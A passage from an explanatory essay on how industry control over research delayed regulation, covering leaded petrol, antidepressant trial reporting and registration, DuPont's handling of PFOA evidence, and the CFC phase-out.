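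Kehoe also insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted the product, and he criticised the studies that tried to. Requiring proof keeps governments from banning many harmless substances on suspicion, but it is fair only if somebody other than the seller can collect that proof. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that the ability to measure small amounts of lead became widespread only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Researchers who did find harm could also face pressure. After Randolph Byers found in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning had behaviour problems, lead industry officials offered him research money and, when he refused, threatened to sue.

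The rule also made delay profitable, since sales continued for as long as proof was missing.

Kehoe's main error was to conclude that lead was natural in the body because ordinary people had it. By then, industry had spread lead through air, food and dust, so ordinary people were contaminated too. Comparing heavily exposed workers with them could show only the effects of additional lead. The 1925 committee's comparison group had a similar flaw, because its members lived and worked around the same Ohio cities as the exposed men.

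Later measurements indicate the size of the error. In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996, with lead almost gone from petrol, the average had dropped to 3.6. Cuts in other sources, such as paint and food cans, caused some of the fall, but more than three-quarters of the earlier "normal" level was avoidable.

### An outsider with a clean laboratory

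Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to study lead pollution by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from meteorites, in which uranium slowly decays into lead. Lead from the air, water, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. By developing strict controls to keep it out, he discovered that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background level.

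In a 1965 paper, Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He also attacked Kehoe's threshold as an opinion without evidence. Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but favoured publication so that others could demolish the argument.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified at Senate hearings in June 1966. Kehoe maintained that his research had settled the matter and that there was no need to consider alternatives to lead. Patterson said that health agencies should not be working with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

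The industry had some power over Patterson. He lost research funding, and members of Caltech's board of visitors who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to let him go. But he found other funders, and his later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that much of the lead had arrived since the industrial revolution. A scientist whose whole field depended on Ethyl's money would probably have found no other funder.

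### How lead left petrol

Patterson's evidence was only part of the reason for the phase-out. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and carmakers planned to achieve them with catalytic converters, but lead ruins converters. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* gives this as the reason for removing lead. General Motors was already working on converters when it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. After the sale, it had little profit to lose from a phase-out, and leaded petrol would damage the converters it was developing.

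The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had a health case for regulating leaded petrol, and needed evidence for it that was independent of the industry. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the agency had commissioned a report from the National Academy of Sciences, published in 1972. Several panel members and contributors had ties to oil and lead additive companies, so the EPA did not base its assessment on the report. The lead industry used the report in its publicity.

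In 1973 the EPA ordered refineries to gradually reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl sued and won before a panel of judges in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976. It held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, so the law no longer supported Kehoe's rule. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams.

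The industry kept disputing the science. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. In 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry, which a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested. The inquiry cleared him.

### Medicines: evidence before sale

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, as Henderson wanted. An American company cannot sell a new medicine until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence from trials. The company still pays for the trials. But it must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use, state in advance exactly how it will measure and analyse the results, and hand over the raw data for the FDA's statisticians to check.

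The FDA knows which trials to expect, so it can tell whether a company has reported them all, which closes the gap in Milgrom's argument. A company also loses by delaying, because it earns nothing from the drug until the FDA has the evidence.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to find out what people outside the agency weren't seeing. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each.

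| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% were. In 11 of the articles, the main result the company had planned to report was not significant. Nine left it out, two played it down, and all 11 highlighted a more favourable result.

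The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues found that the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data but 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. All the drugs did beat a placebo, but patients were accepting side effects for a smaller benefit than their doctors believed.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had turned them down. Companies chose what to highlight in the articles they did submit, so they probably bear a good part of the responsibility. The study covered only benefits, so it shows little about how often companies fail to publish evidence of harm.

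The FDA's reviews were technically public throughout, but for the eight older drugs the researchers had to borrow paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The agency is still working on making its files easier to see. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA's plans for 2026 include a rule to let it release complete response letters without waiting for a request. In these letters, the FDA tells a company why it will not yet approve a drug.

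### What public registration changed

The FDA's internal register did not help doctors, so public ones followed. The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered at the start. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post results.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 that way. Journals reported seven of the other 15 (47%) in line with the FDA's judgment, up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in apparent benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only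 doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

The 2022 study's list of trials also gives registry numbers, so readers can sort the 15 unsuccessful trials by whether they were on a public register.

| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | Published in line with the FDA | Merged into one positive article | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a public register (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Not on one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

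All six missing trials were unregistered, which fits the idea that a company finds it hard to hide a trial that outsiders know about. The evidence is weak, though, because five of the six were of a single drug, vilazodone, and one company's habits could explain them. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have made companies more careful.

### Heart trials before and after registration

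Registration may matter even when the main funder has nothing to sell. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded mainly by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

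The likely mechanism is that researchers could choose their main outcome after seeing the results. If they test a useless drug and measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will appear to show a benefit at the usual standard of significance. They could then call that outcome the main one and report a success. Registration requires them to name the main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, an outcome other than the main one improved significantly, so under the old rules researchers might have claimed a benefit in nearly half of them.

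Ordinary heart care had also improved by around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running its trials. Very large trials tend not to show a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

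The later trials also measured different outcomes. About half of the earlier trials used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This difference explains little of the fall in the success rate, because the rate also fell among the trials that counted events, from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, based on a rough sorting of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list.

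Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. The 12 trials that found a benefit on another outcome are the best reason to think that registration caused part of the drop, but a fall from 57% to 8% is almost certainly too large for registration alone to explain.

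### Rules that companies can ignore

Many researchers and companies still don't post the results of their clinical trials. *FDA Calls for Disclosure of Clinical Trial Results* cites an internal FDA analysis in which 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In spring 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to post results. Some of the trials had public funding, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation.

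Penalties have been rare. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. The most recent formal noncompliance letters went to two companies in October, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. In Europe, half of all drug trials were violating a new transparency law, according to a study cited in Bruckner (2026). That article, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, also describes steps the regulator has since taken.

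The FDA has much more leverage before it approves a drug than afterwards. But it lets companies complete some studies once a product is on sale, when delay costs them much less. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* gives a more reassuring picture. It reports that companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that required them at approval, and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true, since a study can finish years late.

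The evidence before approval may also be getting thinner. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 new approvals have most often relied on one study, and that industry has sponsored a growing share of the studies.

### Money and control

Funding research and controlling who sees it are separate powers. The antidepressant trials come close to showing the effect of control alone, because companies funded the trials that both the FDA and doctors relied on, but only the FDA saw all the results. The Bureau of Mines contract on leaded petrol also separates the two powers, because companies paid for the research throughout but did not gain a veto over what the government could publish until August 1924.

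A regulator can therefore let an industry pay for tests, provided the regulator knows about each test in advance and receives the full results. This costs the regulator less than funding the tests itself and removes most of the industry's information advantage, though the regulator still depends on the industry for the science.

Access to company files would not have been enough for leaded petrol. If the Surgeon General had been able to read every file in Kehoe's laboratory in 1950, he would have found measurements of people who all carried too much lead, and nothing to compare them with. Kehoe had asked the wrong question, and opening files cannot provide studies that nobody has thought of or paid for. The public research that the 1925 committee asked for might have led to findings like Patterson's decades earlier.

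## PFAS chemicals: a reporting law that relied on the makers

Unlike the lead industry, the makers of PFAS chemicals did many of the studies that could have alerted the public to the danger. Their scientists recorded signs of harm from 1961 onwards, and a 1976 US law required the companies to report serious risks to the EPA. But the EPA did not see some of the most important results until 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont sent them in.

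### Chemicals that outsiders had no reason to study

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of more than 12,000 man-made chemicals containing carbon and fluorine. They resist heat, water and grease, so manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, stain-proof fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam. They are called "forever chemicals" because they barely break down in the environment or the body.

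PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, helps to stabilise the reaction that produces Teflon. The American company 3M supplied it to DuPont from 1951 to 2001, and DuPont used it at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reports that by 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA (about 770 tonnes) into the air, the Ohio River and landfills.

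Doctors had no way of knowing that their patients were drinking PFOA, though they could see that their patients smoked. For *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) searched the medical literature from 1940 to 2002 for work on PFAS toxicity and found 595 papers, only 66 of them from before 1980. Outside researchers also lacked materials, because until at least 1990 nobody sold the radioactively labelled PFOA used to follow the chemical through the body.

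### What the companies knew, by year

Gaber and colleagues then read 39 internal documents, dated 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained from DuPont. Shapira and Zingales reviewed thousands more. Together they give this timeline:

| Year | What the companies learned |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used in making Teflon enlarge rats' livers at low doses. DuPont's head of toxicology advises handling them "with extreme care" |
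| 1970 | PFOA is "highly toxic when inhaled" and moderately toxic when swallowed |
| 1978 | Many workers near the Teflon process have raised liver enzymes |
| 1979 | Two dogs die two days after a single dose |
| 1981 | Rat fetuses exposed to PFOA have eye defects, and PFOA crosses the human placenta |
| 1984 | PFOA has reached tap water near the plant |
| 1988 | PFOA causes cancer in animals and might do so in people |
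| 1994 | A 3M plant that makes PFOA reports a possible increase in prostate cancer |

DuPont's response to the enzyme results shows how a company can get rid of a finding without falsifying anything. Its doctor had found raised enzyme levels nearly four times as often in exposed workers as in others. DuPont had two laboratories re-examine the samples. Their measurements broadly agreed, but they defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the wider definition, under which most of the worrying results counted as normal.

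Gaber and colleagues say the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community, which is probably the longest defensible estimate. In 1980 the medical director of 3M published a study showing that these chemicals stayed in workers' blood, though he reported no ill effects. Academic papers later in the decade described liver damage in animals, and one warned of a possible "severe health risk". The gap between what the companies knew and what outsiders knew was wider for evidence about people, and for the contaminated water, which outsiders did not know about at all.

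The documents show companies withholding findings much more than manufacturing doubt. Gaber and colleagues found no sign of a programme to fund favourable research, such as the tobacco companies had. But these 39 documents are a tiny part of the more than 690,000 that Bilott went through, and a lawyer trying to prove that a company knew of a danger would mostly pick out documents that show hidden findings.

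The tactics also seem to have changed after the secret became public. In 2003 a public relations firm, the Weinberg Group, proposed that DuPont arrange for articles disputing the link between PFOA and birth defects. It also suggested hiring leading scientists, partly to keep them from testifying for the other side. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes industry documents about a plan to "command the science" on PFAS.

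### The babies of 1981

In March 1981 3M told DuPont that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont's scientists judged the study valid, and the company moved women out of the PFOA unit. It also looked into its workers' recent pregnancies. Shapira and Zingales count seven babies, two with eye or nostril defects, while Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies and the same two babies with defects. Umbilical cord blood contained PFOA, the first direct evidence that it passed from mother to child in humans.

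If about 3% of babies have a birth defect, the chance of two or more in a group of seven is under 2%. These defects also resembled the ones in the rats. Two cases in seven births cannot prove that PFOA was the cause, but that is a rate of 29%, and DuPont's own plan for the survey had treated 20% as alarming.

In April 1981 DuPont told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8", its name for PFOA, and would investigate further. It may not have had the cord-blood results yet, because the EPA dates them to that June. DuPont did not publish the results afterwards or report them to the EPA, and Gaber and colleagues found that it did not tell its workers about them either.

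Independent scientists eventually linked PFOA to other diseases, but not to birth defects. The 1981 results may therefore have been a false alarm, but a regulator could have found out decades earlier by ordering a larger study.

### The duty to report substantial risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was the first comprehensive US law on industrial chemicals. Under section 8(e), a company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty lasts until the company reports the information or knows that the EPA already has it.

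The EPA depended on these reports because the Act let chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, stay there. The agency needed evidence of a substantial risk before it could require tests of an existing chemical, and the company usually held that evidence. DuPont and other large manufacturers had helped shape the Act.

Section 8(e) let the company judge first whether a risk was substantial, so it could tell itself that it had evidence of some risk but not a substantial one. The section also did not require anyone to run a test. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure. The company eventually refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued", which fits Polinsky and Shavell's warning that disclosure duties discourage testing.

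Some of DuPont's other choices made a report less likely or less useful. Its guideline for the public was one part of PFOA per billion parts of water, close to the lowest level it could detect. When local water exceeded this, DuPont eventually raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. It also switched to an outside laboratory whose readings were about half as high. Its reports to the EPA used several names for the chemical, such as APFO, FC-143 and C8, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports.

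The law also let companies claim that details of a report were trade secrets. Shapira and Zingales describe companies that reported a hazard but left out the chemical's name. DuPont made such a claim for three PFAS that it had tested on rats in 1997, so the EPA's public account of the case describes the studies without naming the chemicals. An outside scientist who read it would learn that the chemicals were dangerous to inhale but not which chemicals to test for.

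In May 1997, while overseeing a waste permit for Washington Works, the EPA asked DuPont for all "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and left out the 1981 cord-blood data. Officials did not know the data existed, so they could not tell that anything was missing.

Companies also failed to report on chemicals other than PFOA. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced penalties if they handed over reports they should already have filed. About 11,000 came in, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. If all of them were overdue, companies had been reporting only about one case in five. Some companies probably sent in harmless results to be safe, so the true reporting rate may have been higher.

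### A record penalty and a month or two of profit

The EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004 and settled in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA (2005) said this was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. The previous record penalty under section 8(e) was $1 million.

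The law allowed a far larger penalty. In a memo defending the settlement, the EPA calculated that hiding the cord-blood data alone could have cost DuPont $183.8 million, at up to $27,500 a day for almost 20 years. But the EPA was unsure a judge would agree that DuPont's silence had directly disrupted the agency's work, or that it could collect penalties for days more than five years before the complaint.

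| Judge's view of the cord-blood charge | Highest penalty |
|---|---|
| Direct disruption, all 20 years count | $183.8 million |
| Direct disruption, only the last five years count | $16.6 million |
| No direct disruption, all 20 years count | $6.1 million |
| No direct disruption, only the last five years count | about $0.6 million |

The last row combines the agency's two calculations. A judge could also have thrown out the charge as too old. Given that range, $10.25 million was a reasonable settlement. Its size reflects weaknesses in the law more than timid negotiation.

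The agency's amnesty programme had weakened a second charge, about the contaminated drinking water. DuPont had joined the programme and argued that the agreement it signed waived penalties for this kind of data. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement.

In 1984 DuPont's managers estimated that giving up PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The $16.5 million settlement equaled one or two months of that profit, before allowing for 21 years of inflation. Gaber and colleagues note that it was less than 2% of the business's 2005 revenue of about $1 billion.

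The EPA expected the penalty to deter other companies, and it noticed a marked increase in reports after filing the complaint. But DuPont later paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### The choice in 1984

DuPont employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. In May 1984, the heads of the company's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

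A memo of the meeting survives, with estimates of cost. Shapira and Zingales used it to work out what each choice was worth in 1984, converting later sums into 1984 values:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from continuing to use PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
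| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases in the six nearest water districts, uses the low end of each range of extra cases, and leaves out environmental damage and patients' suffering. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the harm would still have cost about twice as much as the incinerator. On the original estimate, the incinerator was worth building even if it prevented only about 5% of the harm.

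For DuPont's shareholders the comparison was different, because they would pay the penalties rather than the full cost of the harm. In the inequality from the first section, B is the $18.8 million saved by not building the incinerator, and the discounted cost of exposure is $100 million. Polluting pays when

$18.8 million > p × $100 million

which means whenever p, the chance of getting caught and punished, is below about 19%.

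DuPont's payments added up to more than $1.1 billion but were worth far less in 1984, mostly because they came so much later. The largest, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984 at the study's interest rate of 9.8%. The 2005 payments, about $474 million, were worth roughly twice that in 1984 because they came 12 years sooner. The EPA's $16.5 million was worth about $2 million, so on its own it could not have justified the incinerator even if DuPont had been certain to pay it.

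The 19% break-even chance depends on how long the incinerator runs and on the discount rate. The study's figure of $18.8 million matches the cost of running the incinerator forever. If DuPont had switched it off in 2013, when it stopped using PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even chance about 15%. But ten-year government debt yielded 13.5% at the time of the meeting, and using that as the discount rate raises the break-even chance to about 27%.

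Whether to tell the EPA was a separate decision, with potentially much more at stake. If a report had led to a ban, DuPont would have lost profits worth $1.1 billion to avoid penalties worth $100 million, so staying silent would have been more profitable even if the company was certain to be found out. If the EPA had only ordered DuPont to install an incinerator, reporting would have cost the company little, but DuPont could not be sure of that outcome in advance.

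### How likely exposure looked

The managers expected a heavy bill if the facts came out. Company insiders called PFOA their "number one legal issue". No surviving document shows what odds they gave to exposure, so Shapira and Zingales argue indirectly that the odds must have seemed lower than 19%. They list four things that went unexpectedly badly for DuPont:

1. The plaintiffs found a lawyer, Bilott, who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
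2. DuPont's lawyers wrote frankly in emails, at a time when few people realised that courts could obtain them.
3. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
4. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a huge health study instead of simply handing it out.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. This probably understates the chance of exposure, because there were other routes to discovery. For example, 3M announced in 2000 that it was phasing out a related chemical because it persisted in the environment and in people's blood, which might have drawn attention to PFOA without any lawsuit. The large number of overdue reports in 1991 is better evidence that a manager in 1984 had little to fear.

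The managers personally had even less to fear. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the press took a serious interest in 2003. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that connected any of the 29 with the pollution. The obituary of Richard Heckert, who ran the company in the late 1980s, praised him for ending DuPont's production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer.

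Shapira and Zingales suggest making polluters pay more interest for the years before a judgement. If everything DuPont paid had carried interest at 9.8% from 1984, the break-even chance would have fallen below 2%. This overstates the interest a court could impose, since much of the pollution came after 1984, but it shows how much of DuPont's advantage came from paying late. Shapira and Zingales are wary of simply raising fines, because larger fines give companies more reason to suppress evidence.

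### From one farm to 69,000 blood samples

In 1984, the year of the meeting, DuPont bought part of the Tennant family's farm and turned it into a landfill for waste from the plant. Almost 300 of the family's cattle later died. Local regulators blamed poor care. The Tennants had never heard of PFOA, but they suspected the landfill, and in 1998 they sued DuPont.

The Tennants reached Bilott through a family connection. He noticed a passing reference to an obscure chemical in the tens of thousands of pages that DuPont had to hand over, and pursued it. In March 2001 he sent the EPA the cord-blood results and years of water tests. The Tennants settled confidentially that year, but the EPA already had the documents.

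Members of their church shunned the family for suing the area's largest employer, and people walked out of restaurants when they came in. Victims said local journalists would not cover the story. National reporters reported it only when the lawsuits gave them documents they could quote safely.

Residents of six water districts then sued as a group, and DuPont settled in November 2004 for $107 million. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes the study that followed. Anyone who had used the contaminated water for at least a year could receive $150 for answering a health survey and $250 for giving blood. In 13 months, 69,030 people took part. Their typical PFOA level was 33 parts per billion, compared with about five for Americans in general.

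The organisers sent duplicate samples to a second laboratory to check the first. The first laboratory's results for the early months were about 30% too high, so it retested about 25,000 samples. DuPont had also used second laboratories, but it had kept whichever reading or definition suited it. The organisers had set their procedure beforehand, and they corrected an error that had made the contamination look worse than it was.

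The C8 Science Panel, made up of three epidemiologists, assessed whether PFOA probably caused disease. The residents' lawyers and DuPont chose its members jointly, according to West Virginia University's *Science Panel*. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. DuPont lost several early trials over individual illnesses and in 2017 settled about 3,500 claims for $670 million.

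DuPont paid for this research, as it had for the earlier toxicology, but could no longer choose the questions or control who saw the answers. The arrangement worked well, but it took a lawsuit to create, and more than 60 years had passed since the plant began using PFOA.

### The companies' position

DuPont admitted no liability in 2005. A spokesperson said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). The company said it had already given the agency similar data from animals, and that the cord-blood results merely confirmed those data and did not establish a substantial risk. This argument is weak because regulators give human data more weight when they otherwise have only animal studies.

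The companies had a better case on scientific uncertainty. A 1993 study found no increase in deaths from liver disease among exposed workers, and one that 3M funded in 1996 found no clinical liver damage. As late as 2009, Frisbee and colleagues described the research on people as inconsistent. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales also found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to hurt anyone.

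But the 1984 memo left out important findings, and the company then declined to pay for research that could have settled the matter. It set strict exposure limits for its own employees and monitored them, but the memo gives no safe level for the neighbours.

### Later rules and settlements

Since Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the EPA has had to assess existing chemicals systematically instead of waiting for evidence from their makers, and it can demand more information before a new chemical goes on sale. A December 2019 law added 172 PFAS to the national register where factories report their chemical releases. Outsiders therefore have the names of chemicals to look for, though these 172 are a small fraction of all PFAS.

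In 2024 the EPA limited PFOA in drinking water to four parts per trillion. DuPont's original guideline, which the company found too strict to keep, was one part per billion, 250 times the new limit. The EPA also classed PFOA as a hazardous substance, which made it possible to sue over the cost of cleaning it up. In May 2025, 3M settled New Jersey's PFAS claims.

Later payments do little to change the 1984 calculation. At the study's interest rate, each $1 billion DuPont paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million at the time of the meeting. DuPont has also spun off the business that used PFOA, which may protect it from some future claims.

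By 2013 DuPont had replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS. GenX is supposed to persist for less time in the environment, but its long-term effects on health are still uncertain.

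## Ozone-depleting gases and fossil fuels: how much profit was at stake

In March 1988, while DuPont was still keeping its PFOA results from the EPA, it announced that it would stop making the gases that damage the ozone layer. Oil companies faced with evidence of global warming made no such promise. In both cases, companies could dispute the evidence but could not hide the harm, because public bodies such as NASA measured the atmosphere themselves.

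The amount of profit at stake does not fully explain why DuPont and Exxon acted differently. The gases brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, while Exxon earned most of its money from oil and gas. But DuPont fought regulation of the gases for 12 years before it changed sides, so having little at stake was not enough to make it cooperate.

### The 1974 hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), like the lead additive, came out of General Motors' laboratories in the 1920s. They were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts DuPont's share of CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s at over half in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide.

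In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using an instrument he had invented, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. Their 1974 paper described a chain of events:

1. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine.
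2. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen.
3. The chlorine survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules.
4. The thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone when a DuPont vice president told Congress that the idea that CFCs destroy it was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). The company asked for a delay of two or three years while the industry paid for research, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, it also promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper.

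Customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In a study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, Brigitte Smith (1998) reports that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. When the EPA proposed regulating other uses in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal.

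The industry's doubts had some basis at this point. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in the early 1980s it cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

### Measurements that companies did not control

Scientists had long recorded ozone levels from the ground, and anyone could analyse the figures. A 1981 assessment held by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, compares three analyses for 1970 to 1979:

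| Who analysed the measurements | Change in ozone, 1970–79 |
|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin | +0.8% (± 1.35) |
| Princeton University | +1.7% (± 2.0) |
| DuPont | +1.0% (± 1.2) |

None of the three found a clear change in either direction. DuPont's result suited the company, but two universities had reached much the same answer from the same data, so a regulator had good reason to believe it. No regulator could check DuPont's blood tests for PFOA this way.

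In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, far larger than models had predicted. Scientists still disagreed about the cause. In September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into the "ozone hole" with instruments to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction suspected of destroying the ozone. As the plane entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply, according to the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988).

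CFC producers also funded a lot of atmospheric research. DuPont alone spent about $1 million a year on it in the decade after 1972. The spending gave the company expertise and a role in the debate, but no power to block what others published.

### DuPont changes sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. In almost every scenario the ozone layer thinned significantly. They advised limiting production to its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, the Alliance and then DuPont announced support for international limits.

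Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve CFC production by about 2000. DuPont supported the treaty, preferring it to the faster phase-out that the EPA wanted in the United States. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its promise from the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

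Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. About a week later, on 24 March, DuPont called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted that the company gave no date.

DuPont said it had based the decision on science alone, and one of its managers testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The manager may be right about that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made its real choice in 1986. McFarland was also the panel's only member from industry, so when Heckert wrote to the senators on 4 March, McFarland presumably knew roughly what the panel would report, though it is less clear whether Heckert did.

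### What DuPont stood to lose and gain

DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, which Brigitte Smith puts at 2% of its total sales. CFCs probably made up a smaller share of its profit. In the early 1980s they earned only about 3% on sales after tax, or about $18 million a year. If DuPont as a whole earned 5% on sales, CFCs supplied a little over 1% of its profit. Their share may have been larger in the 1970s, before DuPont grew by buying the oil and coal company Conoco in 1981.

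DuPont also stood to gain from regulation. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but expected them to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were available. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont was one of the few companies with the skill and capital to supply it.

A rough calculation shows how switching from CFCs to alternatives could pay. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. At a required return of 8%, it had to earn $40 million a year on that investment, plus $18 million to replace its profit on CFCs. If it sold 40% of its old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double to $1.2 billion, and a margin of about 5% would cover the $58 million. If it kept only 20% of the volume, it would need a margin of nearly 10%.

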